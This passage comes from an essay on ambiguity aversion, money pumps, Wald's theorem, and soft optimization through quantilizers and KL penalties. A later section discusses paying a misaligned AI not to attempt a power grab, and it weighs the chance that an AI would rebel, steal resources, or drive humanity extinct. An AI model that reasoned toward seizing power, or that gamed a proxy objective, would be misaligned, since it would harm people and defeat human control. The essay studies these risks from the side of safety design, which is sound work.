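Others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both, since it need not use the same probability in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled a general's definition of a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2, and added that he was "sure that cowards may be rational". Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also disputes Elga's principle. These replies are plausible when the offers come months apart,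 or from people who may know more than the agent does. They are weak in Elga's case, because the agent knows about both bets and maxmin itself ranks accepting both above accepting neither.

### Money pumps

Consistent planning works less well when the agent learns something between choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) studies cases in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay for one swap after another until it is back where it started, but it can stop in time if it looks ahead. Gustafsson therefore designs money pumps in which looking ahead leads the agent to pay.

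His money pump for Ellsberg's preferences works like Raiffa's coin example. Suppose a maxmin agent with the full set of priors holds Raiffa's second package (f2 on heads, f3 on tails), which it values at 5. It knows that after the toss an exploiter will offer to replace f2 with f1, or f3 with f4, for a fee of 1. It will accept either offer, because after the fee it values f1 at 2.33 and f4 at 5.67, compared with 0 for f2 and 3.33 for f3. Before the toss, however, it values the package with those swaps at only 4. The exploiter now offers not to propose the swaps if the agent pays 0.5. The agent pays and is left with 4.5, when it could have kept 5 by refusing every offer.

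This argument requires the agent to combine the odds of the coin with those of the urn, which some people decline to do. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, give an argument that doesn't use the coin. They assume that the agent prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3, can rank all acts consistently before and after it learns something, and would pay at least a little for what it prefers. They also assume consequentialism, in a form they call Learning Elimination.

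In the urn example, the agent will again learn whether the ball is yellow, and "not yellow" leaves only a choice between black (f1 or f3) and red (f2 or f4). There are two possibilities:

- The agent then likes black at least as much as red. It prefers f4 to f3 now, but it will rank f3 at least as high after "not yellow", and after "yellow" both pay 10.
- The agent then prefers red to black. It prefers f1 to f2 now, but it will prefer f2 after "not yellow", and after "yellow" both pay 0.

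Either way, the agent knows that whatever it learns, its current preference will disappear or reverse. This cannot happen to a Bayesian, because the value it gives an act now is an average of the values it would give the act after each possible announcement.

Elga and Gustafsson turn this reversal into a money pump. Suppose the maxmin agent holds f4 less a fee of 0.1, a bet it values at 6.57. It can pay another 0.1 to keep this bet and hear nothing, or it can hear the announcement and then choose between keeping the bet and swapping it for f3. After "yellow", f3 pays 10 and the agent's own bet pays 9.9, so it would swap. After "not yellow", f3 is worth 3.33 and its own bet is worth −0.1, so it would also swap. The agent would therefore end up with f3 if it heard the announcement. Beforehand, it values f3 at only 3.33, so it pays the extra 0.1 to avoid hearing it. It could have kept its bet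 without the extra fee by hearing the announcement and declining to swap.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples already showed agents paying to avoid information. Elga and Gustafsson's proof is more general, because it covers any theory that meets its premises, including theories that nobody has proposed yet. They also give a version for agents that do not look ahead. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a method that produces Ellsberg's choices, and its author says the method is immune to money pumps. If it is, it must violate one of the premises of Elga and Gustafsson's proof.

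Bewley's agent violates the premise that it can rank all acts. Because it cannot rank f1 and f2, it also cannot rank f2 and f1 less 0.1, so it might swap f1 for f2 and then f2 for f1 less 0.1. Inertia prevents this sequence. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for agents with gaps in their ranking. His argument assumes a principle of precaution, on which an agent should pay to avoid a later choice that might leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. This principle is harder to accept than his other premises, because the agent controls the later choice and can make it well.

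Hanany and Klibanoff's agent avoids exploitation by letting its later ranking depend on its earlier plan. Gustafsson argues against several versions of this strategy. If the agent follows the plan while preferring not to, it acts against everything it cares about then. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, the need for the change counts against the original preferences. If it comes to care about not having been money-pumped, it cares about a sunk cost. The objection about changed preferences is the least convincing, because Hanany and Klibanoff's agent never gives up its initial preferences for f1 over f2 and for f4 over f3. It only denies that there is a correct later ranking independent of the plan. The drawback is that a prize it can no longer win affects its bet.

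A defender can also accept all the premises and say that the payment is sensible. On Siniscalchi's view, the agent is paying to prevent a choice that it would otherwise make. Gustafsson replies, in the case of cyclic preferences, that the payment may well be rational given the agent's preferences, but that only those preferences stop the agent from keeping the free option. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. Still, their result undermines Ellsberg's claim that his cautious choosers do not end up "throwing away utility", because anyone who judges the remaining options by what can still happen has to admit that these choosers sometimes do.

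### Wald's theorem

The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, seems to show that only Bayesians avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Abraham Wald proved in 1947 that, under certain conditions, every undominated way of making decisions is optimal for some prior. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz 1951) deals with the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

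The idea behind it is geometric. Suppose the urn holds either no red balls or 60, and each bet is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in those two cases. The bet on black is at (3.33, 3.33), the bet on red at (0, 6.67) and the bet on yellow at (6.67, 0). An agent that can also randomize among the bets with known odds can reach every point between them. An undominated option lies on the outer edge of the resulting region, so a straight line can pass through it with every other option on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the weights of a prior for which that option is best. Here all three bets lie on one line, and the prior gives the two cases equal weight.

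If someone removes a black ball, the coin toss between red and yellow beats black in both cases, so black is no longer the best option under any prior.

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies Wald's theorem to ambiguity. An agent that follows Wald's approach may have preferences that do not fit expected utility, but it always chooses as though it maximized expected utility. This holds even for Wald's minmax rule, which minimizes the worst expected loss. The result requires that the agent can randomize and sticks to whatever the random device selects. Under these conditions, worst-case reasoning in a single decision problem is not wasteful, and an observer cannot distinguish it from Bayesian reasoning with a suitable prior.

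The theorem allows the prior to change from one problem to the next. If the options are f1 and f2, choosing f1 is optimal for any prior that gives red a probability of at most 1/3. If they are f3 and f4, choosing f4 is optimal for any prior that gives red a probability of at least 1/3. A prior of exactly 1/3 fits both choices, but an agent with that prior would pay nothing to get f1 instead of f2, or f4 instead of f3. An agent who would pay in both cases is using a different prior in each, which the theorem allows as long as the problems are separate.

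In Elga's example, refusing bet A is optimal if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, and refusing bet B is optimal if it is at most 0.4, so each refusal is undominated on its own. When the two decisions are combined, however, accepting both bets beats refusing both, so no prior supports refusing both. The theorem therefore constrains an agent more when the agent treats more decisions as one. An agent that made a single undominated plan for its whole life and carried it out would act as though it had one prior throughout, even if it chose the plan by looking at worst cases and did not believe that prior.

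The same issue affects experiments, where researchers often ask people for several decisions and then pay for one chosen at random. If someone bets on an unknown event in one decision and against it in another, the random selection works as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin. Some theorists, including Kuzmics, argue that this makes ambiguity aversion impossible to observe. Baillon, Halevy and Li point out in *Randomize at your own Risk* that these arguments assume people consider all their decisions together and the unknown event is settled before the random selection.

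In financial markets, an ambiguity-averse investor who knows the price of an asset may decline to trade over a wide range of prices, like the agent that buys the red ticket only below 2.22 and sells it only above 4.44. No expected utility maximizer does this. But investors can also use limit orders, which are instructions to trade at stated prices that they give before they know the market price. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that every investment choice an ambiguity-averse investor makes with limit orders matches that of some expected utility maximizer.

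### Lower earnings on average

When an agent can bet only on black or red, whether ambiguity aversion lowers its average earnings depends on what the urns contain. Suppose it faces many urns, each with one black ball removed. If the urns hold 30 red balls on average, always choosing black costs the agent 0.11 per bet. If they hold 25 on average, red earns 2.81 per bet and black earns 3.26, so the ambiguity-averse agent does better than a Bayesian who assumed an even split between red and yellow. The charge that ambiguity aversion lowers earnings therefore depends on the Bayesian's probabilities being roughly right. It doesn't depend on this when the agent can also bet on yellow, because tossing a coin to choose between red and yellow then earns more on average than black, whatever the urns contain.

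Maxmin can lead to much larger losses than this. In the earlier example of the urn with 30 black balls, the agent is sure there are between 20 and 40 red ones, so it would take a sure 2.3 over a bet on red. Over many such urns, taking the 2.3 instead of betting gains an average of 0.08 per urn if they all hold 20 red balls, loses 1.03 if they average 30, and loses 2.14 if they all hold 40. The agent could defend risking such large losses for so small a gain if it had strong evidence that most urns hold close to 20 red balls, but it would then be relying on a judgment of likelihood that maxmin leaves out.

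## Putting caution in the utilities instead of the decision rule

Someone who takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing gives up $10 on average. This is consistent with expected utility theory if the person values the first $40 more than the next $60. Economists call this risk aversion, and it comes from a concave utility function for money. It affects choices even when the person knows all the odds. Ambiguity aversion is a response to unknown odds, and it can affect choices even when the prizes are measured in utility.

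Risk aversion cannot explain why people choose both f1 and f4, because all four bets have the same two possible prizes. A critic of ambiguity aversion can accept this and still ask whether a careful agent needs any caution beyond what a concave utility function provides.

### The Game of Drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that caution belongs in an agent's utilities rather than its decision rule. He compares a sure $100 with a roll of a thousand-sided die that costs him $898 on a 1 and pays him $101 on anything else. The die pays a tenth of a cent more on average, but he takes the sure $100 because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollar would help. If the amounts were units of utility, he would roll the die, since the numbers would already include the pain of losing and any wish for security. On this view, an agent that still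 wants to decline the roll has measured its utilities wrongly.

He then tries to show that maxmin does not provide the caution people want from it. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expected value $3) | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expected value $5) | $3 |
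| Drawer B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 | $2 |

Maxmin picks drawer A, and 99% of the time the player loses $1,000. Soares expects most people to choose B. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes equally likely and values money in proportion to its amount would also choose B, since B is worth $6 on average and A is worth $4.

The example shows that maxmin guards only against the uncertainty that the agent has labelled ambiguous, which here is the uncertainty about which box it faces. The agent treats the odds inside drawer A as known and gambles on them as freely as a Bayesian would. If it treated those odds as ambiguous too, and thought that the chance of winning in drawer A might be as low as 0.9%, the worst case for A would be an expected loss of $97.30, and it would choose B.

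A Bayesian who values money in proportion to its amount would also accept the frequent loss, since it chooses drawer A if it is more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1. And if drawer A held a sure $3 in Box 1 and a sure $5 in Box 2, maxmin would still choose it, and the choice would not seem reckless. The example is alarming because the dollar loss is large, and Soares's own advice deals with that. Suppose the agent has $10,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. In either box, drawer A is then as bad as losing about $772 for certain, so a maxmin agent chooses B. The same agent still chooses f1 and f4 when it bets on the urn. The Game of Drawers is therefore a good objection to using maxmin in place of a concave utility function, but not to using both.

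Concave utility can also imitate ambiguity aversion. Soares says he would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that pays $2,000,001 if a coin landed heads, or for the matching ticket on tails, because losing a million dollars would be a disaster. He would accept the two together for a sure gain of $1. At low stakes, the two kinds of caution lead to different choices. If each ticket costs $1 and pays $2.10, a loss hardly matters, and a Bayesian who thinks heads and tails are equally likely buys either one. A maxmin agent who thinks the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% still refuses each ticket on its own, because in the worst case it is worth only 84 cents.

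### Where to draw the line around ambiguity

Soares also objects that the label is arbitrary. He argues that all uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge, but maxmin treats part of it as a feature of the world that nature could exploit. An agent cannot assume the worst case about everything, because there is always some tiny chance that all its beliefs are wrong and disaster will follow, so it has to choose which uncertainties to treat this way.

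Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018) discusses a proposal by the economist Massimo Marinacci to separate physical uncertainty, which is randomness in a process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of how the process works. In the urn example, uncertainty about the draw is physical, and uncertainty about the number of red balls is epistemic. A defender of the smooth model can try to use this distinction to justify applying extra caution only to epistemic uncertainty.

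Hill replies that this line does not track how sure the agent is. He imagines a policy maker who gets the same probabilities from experts in three situations:

- The process is random, and the experts are very confident of the odds.
- The process is not random, but the experts do not fully understand it. They are still very confident of their probabilities.
- The process is again not random, and the experts have no confidence in any probabilities. They give these only because someone insists on numbers.

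The smooth model lets the policy maker choose differently in the first two situations, although the experts are equally confident in both. It requires the same choice in the last two, where their confidence differs greatly. If the reason for caution is weak evidence, the model makes caution depend on the wrong thing. The objection about labels therefore still holds in a weaker form. The agent can have reasons for drawing a line between ambiguous and ordinary uncertainty, but a sharp line doesn't match evidence that comes in degrees.

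### Refusing a bet at any odds

In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match has already been played, and a trusted friend gives the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won. The agent has not worked out whether the sentence is true, but logic determines the answer, so it seems that the sentence's probability should be either 0 or 1. If the agent treats both values as possible and uses maxmin, it will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour.

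If the agent can choose which player to bet on, it can toss Raiffa's coin to get an even chance of winning, although it will want to withdraw once the coin has landed. The coin doesn't help if the bookmaker chooses the player.

A better reply is that the priors should reflect the agent's evidence. A coin that has landed out of sight also shows either heads or tails, yet nobody concludes that the probability of heads must be 0 or 1. A maxmin agent whose probabilities range from 1% to 99% would bet on either player at any odds better than 99 to 1, though it would still have to justify setting the lower limit at 1%.

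The smooth model does not need a cut-off, but it avoids the problem only for some versions of φ, the function that represents dislike of ambiguity. Suppose an agent has 1 unit of utility to stake and thinks its probability of winning is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If φ is the square root, the agent bets whenever a win would bring more than 3 units. If φ(x) = −exp(−x), it refuses to stake the whole unit at any odds, because this function has a ceiling and no prize can make up for the possible loss. It would, however, stake 0.1 units at odds of only 1.12 to 1. Similarly, an agent with variational preferences accepts long odds only if the penalty on the hypothesis that it is certain to lose is larger than the stake.

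The objection therefore defeats maxmin with the full range of probabilities as a general decision rule. It applies to the other models only at high stakes, where turning down a favourable bet is easier to defend.

Soares adds that maxmin agents lose out whenever nature is not hostile. A Bayesian who learns that an opponent is rigging the odds becomes just as defensive, but goes by the ordinary odds when nobody is rigging them. The maxmin agent, he argues, has to stay defensive whatever happens. This is true of an agent whose set of priors never narrows, like the one that learned nothing from 100 tosses of a coin, but an agent that drops or discounts priors that predict badly can become less defensive as it learns. The objection is strongest for an agent that faces many unrelated choices, each with its own unknown odds, because it learns little from one choice about the next.

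### Confidence that depends on the stakes

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, offers a more systematic answer to the charge that maxmin is too cautious. His agent has a series of sets of priors, each inside the next. The smallest contains its best estimates, and the larger ones contain only what it believes with more confidence. A second element, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a set to each decision according to how much is at stake. In its worst-case version, the rule is

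V(f) = the minimum of EU(f, P) over all P in D(f)

where D(f) is the set for the stakes of act f. The principle behind it is that a belief needs more confidence to play a role in a more important decision.

Suppose the agent's best estimate is that the urn holds 30 red balls. The agent is fairly confident that the number is between 20 and 40, but certain only that it is between 0 and 60.

| Prize | Red balls considered | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
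|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 units | 20 to 40 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 5.56 | 6.67 |
| 100 units | 0 to 60 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The agent is indifferent at the lowest prize and chooses f1 and f4 at the higher prizes, much like Ellsberg's cautious choosers. As with ordinary maxmin, nobody can sell it a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because every set of priors it uses contains its best estimates.

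Variational preferences also depend on the stakes, but Hill argues that their penalties mix up what the agent believes with how cautious it is. His model separates the two, so experts can supply the sets and a policy maker can decide how much confidence a decision needs. The experts only have to say which judgments they are more confident in, not how much more confident they are. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) points out that climate scientists already report their findings in a similar way. Their best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled is 3°C. In a 2021 assessment, they expressed high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Someone planning sea defences for a large city might rely on the first judgment and not the second.

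The model has difficulties of its own. Hill sometimes measures the stakes by the largest amount an act can win or lose, so a one-dollar bet that could win a billion dollars counts as a high-stakes decision, and the agent may refuse it. The agent can also lose its caution if it judges bets one at a time. It would pay up to 0.33 for a ticket that pays 1 unit on red. If it bought a hundred tickets separately, it could spend 33 units on a position it would value at 0 if offered all the tickets together. To avoid this, it has to know which decisions belong together, as a maxmin agent must when it faces Elga's two bets. The model also doesn't stop the agent's plans from changing when information arrives. Hill thinks the Bayesian's trouble with thin evidence outweighs any advantage the Bayesian has in such cases.

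### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

A recent proposal for AI safety follows the approach that Soares recommends, putting the caution in the utilities and keeping expected utility as the decision rule. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to them than the last. Its running example uses the function

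u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. The curve has the same shape as the exponential φ above, but here it applies to resources, whether or not the AI knows the odds.

The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. Suppose such an AI thinks an attempt to seize power has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, its developers would have to promise it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. With the function above, no amount of wealth is worth more than 1, so the attempt is worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 is worth 0.98, so cooperating is worth slightly more than rebelling even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will pay.

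Because this AI still maximizes expected utility, the usual money pumps do not work on it. It also makes the same choices however rich it is, and it can ignore unrelated risks, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent has to consider everything it holds. Forethought acknowledges that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but finds no inconsistency that would lead the AI to abandon that preference.

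Making the AI ambiguity-averse would not reliably have the same effect. Suppose it thinks its chance of seizing power is between 30% and 70%, and its chance of receiving the payment is between 20% and 80%. Under maxmin, rebelling is worth about 0.3 and cooperating at most 0.2, so it rebels. Ambiguity aversion favours rebellion here because the AI is less sure that the developers will keep their promise to pay than that it could seize power.

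Risk aversion has limits too. If the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in seizing power than to be paid by its developers, no payment is large enough to deter it. An AI that is too risk-averse may steal a small sum that it is almost sure to get away with instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment. Developers also cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over, so they have to hope that what it learns from small gambles generalizes to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hypothetical choices on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. The best methods of training at low stakes raised that rate to about 70%, which Zhang and colleagues consider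 too low for a reliable failsafe.

The proposal does not correct the AI's goals. Forethought presents this as an advantage, since an AI that wants only to make paperclips can still be safe to employ if it prefers a modest wage to a gamble on taking over. But which outcomes the AI treats as safe depends on its own goals. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was very risk-averse about it, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

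A concave function also doesn't fix a proxy objective that ranks outcomes wrongly, because it discourages gambles on the score but doesn't change the order of sure outcomes. Suppose two plans are certain to get proxy scores of 8 and 10, but the designers would value their results at 7 and 2. Taking square roots changes the scores to 2.83 and 3.16, and the AI still chooses the second plan.

Soares allows that maxmin may be a useful rule of thumb for people, who are overconfident and have to bet with money and time instead of utility. An AI with a proxy objective also lacks the right utilities, and its designers may not be able to say how the proxy goes wrong. To be cautious for that reason, the AI has to be uncertain about the objective itself. It can then average over the objectives its designers might have meant, as a Bayesian would, or guard against the worst case among them.

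## Soft optimization derived as worst-case choice

An AI that guards against the worst objective its designers might have meant needs some limit on how far that objective can differ from the proxy it was given. If the proxy could be wrong by any amount about any action, no action would have a better worst case than another. Designs for soft optimization get this limit from a base distribution over actions that the designers regard as fairly safe, such as the way people already do the task. The designers assume that the proxy may be badly wrong about some actions but is not far wrong on average over the base distribution. Quantilizers and KL penalties, two well-known forms of soft optimization, follow from versions of this assumption if the agent chooses by the worst case.

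### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in 2015. A quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* falls to 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution allows. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

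Suppose the base distribution describes how human traders invest, and the proxy is expected profit.

| Strategy | Base probability | Proxy score | Probability under a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold bonds | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 5 | 0% |
| Pick shares | 15% | 7 | 50% |
| Bet borrowed money on one share | 5% | 10 | 50% |

The top 10% of the base distribution contains all of the borrowed bets and a third of the share picking, so the quantilizer chooses each half the time. Its average score is 8.5, compared with 4.05 for the human traders and 10 for a maximizer.

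An action may also cause harm that the proxy leaves out. Taylor proved that if this harm is never negative, its expected value under a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times its expected value under the base distribution. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so π(a) ≤ B(a)/*q*, where B(a) is the base probability of action a and π(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Multiplying both sides by the action's harm and summing over all actions gives Taylor's bound.

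If betting borrowed money has a hidden cost of 40, the human traders incur an average hidden cost of 2, the quantilizer 20 and the maximizer 40. Now suppose people make such bets only once in 10,000 times, but each one has a hidden cost of 20,000. The human average is still 2, and the quantilizer's expected cost is still at most 20, but the maximizer's is now 20,000. The guarantee depends only on the average hidden cost of what people do, not on how bad the worst action is.

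MIRI presents quantilizing as a precise version of satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing is that an agent could meet its target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if people rarely build maximizers, because the base distribution then gives that action a low probability. One commenter on a later post doubted that this would be enough, because if the base distribution covers a wide range of possible programs, those that create powerful optimizers may make up most of the top fraction. The assumption about average hidden cost would then be false.

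Quantilizers are also hard to build. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and Forethought says how to train one is an open problem. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, sampling N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. This makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so with N at 10 the method has the same limit on hidden cost as a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1. If scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the quantilizer averages 0.95.

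### The quantilizer as a maxmin rule

The guarantee limits the harm a quantilizer can do, but it does not explain why an agent should choose this way. Maxmin gives a reason. Suppose the true objective is V = U − C, where U is the proxy and C is an unknown hidden cost. The agent knows only that C is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most ε. It values each policy by the lowest expected V across all objectives that fit this description.

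To find the worst case for a given policy, imagine an adversary who decides where to put the hidden cost. Adding one unit of cost to action a uses up B(a) of the allowance ε and costs the agent π(a). The adversary does most damage by putting everything on the action with the highest ratio of π(a) to B(a). The worst-case value of the policy is therefore

E_π[U] − ε × the largest value of π(a)/B(a)

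where E_π is the average under the policy. The agent wants a high average score but also wants to avoid making any one action much more likely than it was.

Suppose the agent lets no ratio exceed 1/*q*. It then maximizes its average score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is exactly the quantilizer, and only *q* is left to choose.

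With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 1 − *q*/2. The guaranteed value is

1 − *q*/2 − ε/*q*

which is highest at *q* = √(2ε). If ε is 0.005, the best *q* is 0.1.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
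| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

Choosing from the top 1% has no better guarantee here than imitation. An unrestricted maximizer has no finite guarantee, because it always takes a single action from a continuous range. The base distribution gives any single action a probability of zero, so that action's hidden cost could be any size without changing the average. With only 1,000 equally likely actions, the maximizer's hidden cost could be at most 5.

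The best quantilizer in the example chooses only actions that score above 0.9, and its guaranteed value is also 0.9. The two numbers match because the adversary can cut the true value of every action that scores above 0.9 to exactly 0.9. Averaged over all actions, these cuts come to 0.1²/2 = 0.005, which is the whole allowance. No action is then worth more than 0.9, so no policy can guarantee more than the quantilizer does. For other distributions of scores, the best threshold is the one where cutting the value of every higher-scoring action to the threshold uses up the whole allowance.

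The derivation depends on ε, which the designers must estimate. A commenter on the post that raised the worry about optimizers asked how anyone could learn that a base distribution is safe without running it many times and sampling its most dangerous behaviour. An action with a base probability of one in ten million and a hidden harm of 50,000 would use up the allowance of 0.005, but might not appear in millions of trials.

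### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Taylor's result assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019) drops that assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In Carey's version, the true objective is the proxy plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designers know that the hidden part averages at least −*k* over human demonstrations.

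Suppose that any action can have hidden benefits as high as *c*. A quantilizer then guarantees its average score minus *k*/*q*, as before, and minus a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. This is because the actions it drops may have hidden benefits, which can conceal larger hidden costs among the actions it keeps. For example, careful programmers may write tests that the proxy gives them no credit for. An AI that imitates only the highest-scoring programmers may copy the ones who skip the tests. With *k* at 0.005, *q* at 0.1 and *c* at only 0.01, the guarantee in the example above falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

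| What the designers know about the hidden part | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have an upper limit, but costs may be any size | A quantilizer, for some *q* |
| Costs have an upper limit, but benefits may be any size | Maximizing the proxy or imitating people |
| Neither has a limit | Imitating people |

If no action can have a hidden cost above 0.2, the maximizer in the example guarantees 0.8. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 guarantees only 0.75, because all of its actions could have the full hidden cost if other actions had large hidden benefits. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, any departure from imitation could lose an unlimited amount.

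The last case matters most for an AI with wide-ranging powers, whose actions might do enormous good or harm. In that case, an agent that knows only the average hidden effect of human behaviour has no worst-case reason to quantilize. It also needs a limit on the size of the proxy's errors, so that large unexpected harms from some actions cannot be hidden in the average by unexpected benefits from others.

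### Measuring the error in other ways

Appel (2023), in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, uses a limit of this kind. The true objective V may be higher or lower than the proxy U for any action, but the average absolute difference between them under the base distribution is at most ε. The worst-case value of each policy is the same as in the derivation above, so the best policy is again a quantilizer.

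Appel aims more generally to explain why an agent would ever want to choose at random. An agent with one known utility function never strictly prefers to, because the average of several actions cannot be better than the best of them. If it does randomize, its own standards give it no reason not to switch to the best action. But an agent can strictly prefer to randomize if it has a set of possible utility functions and values each policy by the function that scores it lowest. Appel calls this way of scoring policies an infrafunction. A single action may do terribly under one of the functions, while a random choice among many actions does reasonably well under all of them.

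The average size of the error is one of a family of measures. For any number *p* from 1 upwards, raise the size of each error to the power *p*, average the results under the base distribution and take the *p*th root. A higher *p* gives more weight to large errors. The objectives for which this measure is at most ε form what mathematicians call an L*p* ball around the proxy. Let *w*(a) be the ratio π(a)/B(a). Appel proves that the worst-case value of a policy over the ball is

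E_π[U] − ε × ‖*w*‖_s, where 1/*p* + 1/*s* = 1

Here ‖*w*‖_s is the same kind of measure applied to the ratios, with power *s* in place of *p*. When *p* is 1, *s* is infinite and the measure is the largest ratio, which gives the quantilizer. The best policy in general multiplies the base probability of each action by a constant times

max(U(a) − *b*, 0) raised to the power *p* − 1

for some threshold *b*. The table applies this to scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with ε at 0.005 in each case.

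| Error that is at most 0.005 | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Average size (*p* = 1) | All actions that score above 0.9, equally likely | 0.900 |
| Root of the average square (*p* = 2) | Actions that score above 0.958, with more weight on higher scores | 0.958 |
| Largest size (*p* infinite) | The highest-scoring action | 0.995 |

Each later policy relies on a stronger assumption, so the rising guarantees do not mean that the later policies are safer. If the proxy can be wrong by at most 0.005 about any action, the agent has little to guard against and can simply maximize.

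The case *p* = 2 is linked to a common measure of the distance between distributions, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (*w* − 1)² under the base distribution. The average of *w* is always 1, so the average of *w*² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The worst-case value is therefore

E_π[U] − ε × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the divergence of the policy from the base distribution. An agent that guards against errors with a limited average square thus behaves like one that pays a penalty on chi-squared divergence. The two formulas differ, because the usual penalty has no square root, but they lead to the same policies if the strength of the penalty is right. In the example, a plain chi-squared penalty with a multiplier of about 0.00044 also selects scores above 0.958, with weights that rise in the same way.

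Appel also proves a converse, that every scoring rule for policies that is concave and meets a mild continuity condition is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of objectives. This makes the framework broad, but it weakens any argument from the derivation alone, because a designer who already likes a soft optimizer with such a scoring rule can always find a set of objectives that would justify it. The derivation supports the design only if the set describes what the designer knows about the proxy.

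### The KL penalty as a game

Developers of language models often use a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Hansen and Sargent call relative entropy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgments of a language model's replies, then train the language model to earn high rewards. The language model as it was before this training serves as the base distribution. The trained policy maximizes

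E_π[U] − β × KL(π‖B)

where KL(π‖B) is the average under π of the logarithm of π(a)/B(a), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy makes each reply's probability proportional to B(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

This formula does not mention errors in the reward, but an equivalent one does. Let Δ(a) be an amount by which an adversary lowers the reward for action a, or raises it if Δ(a) is negative. Then

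β × KL(π‖B) = the maximum over all Δ of E_π[Δ] − β log E_B[exp(Δ/β)]

where E_B is the average under the base distribution. To see why, take any Δ and let T be the distribution proportional to B(a) × exp(Δ(a)/β). Some algebra turns the expression on the right into β × KL(π‖B) − β × KL(π‖T). The divergence of one distribution from another is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same. The maximum is therefore β × KL(π‖B), and the adversary reaches it by choosing Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/B(a)), which makes T equal to π.

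Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[U] − β × KL(π‖B) = the minimum over all Δ of E_π[U − Δ] + β log E_B[exp(Δ/β)]

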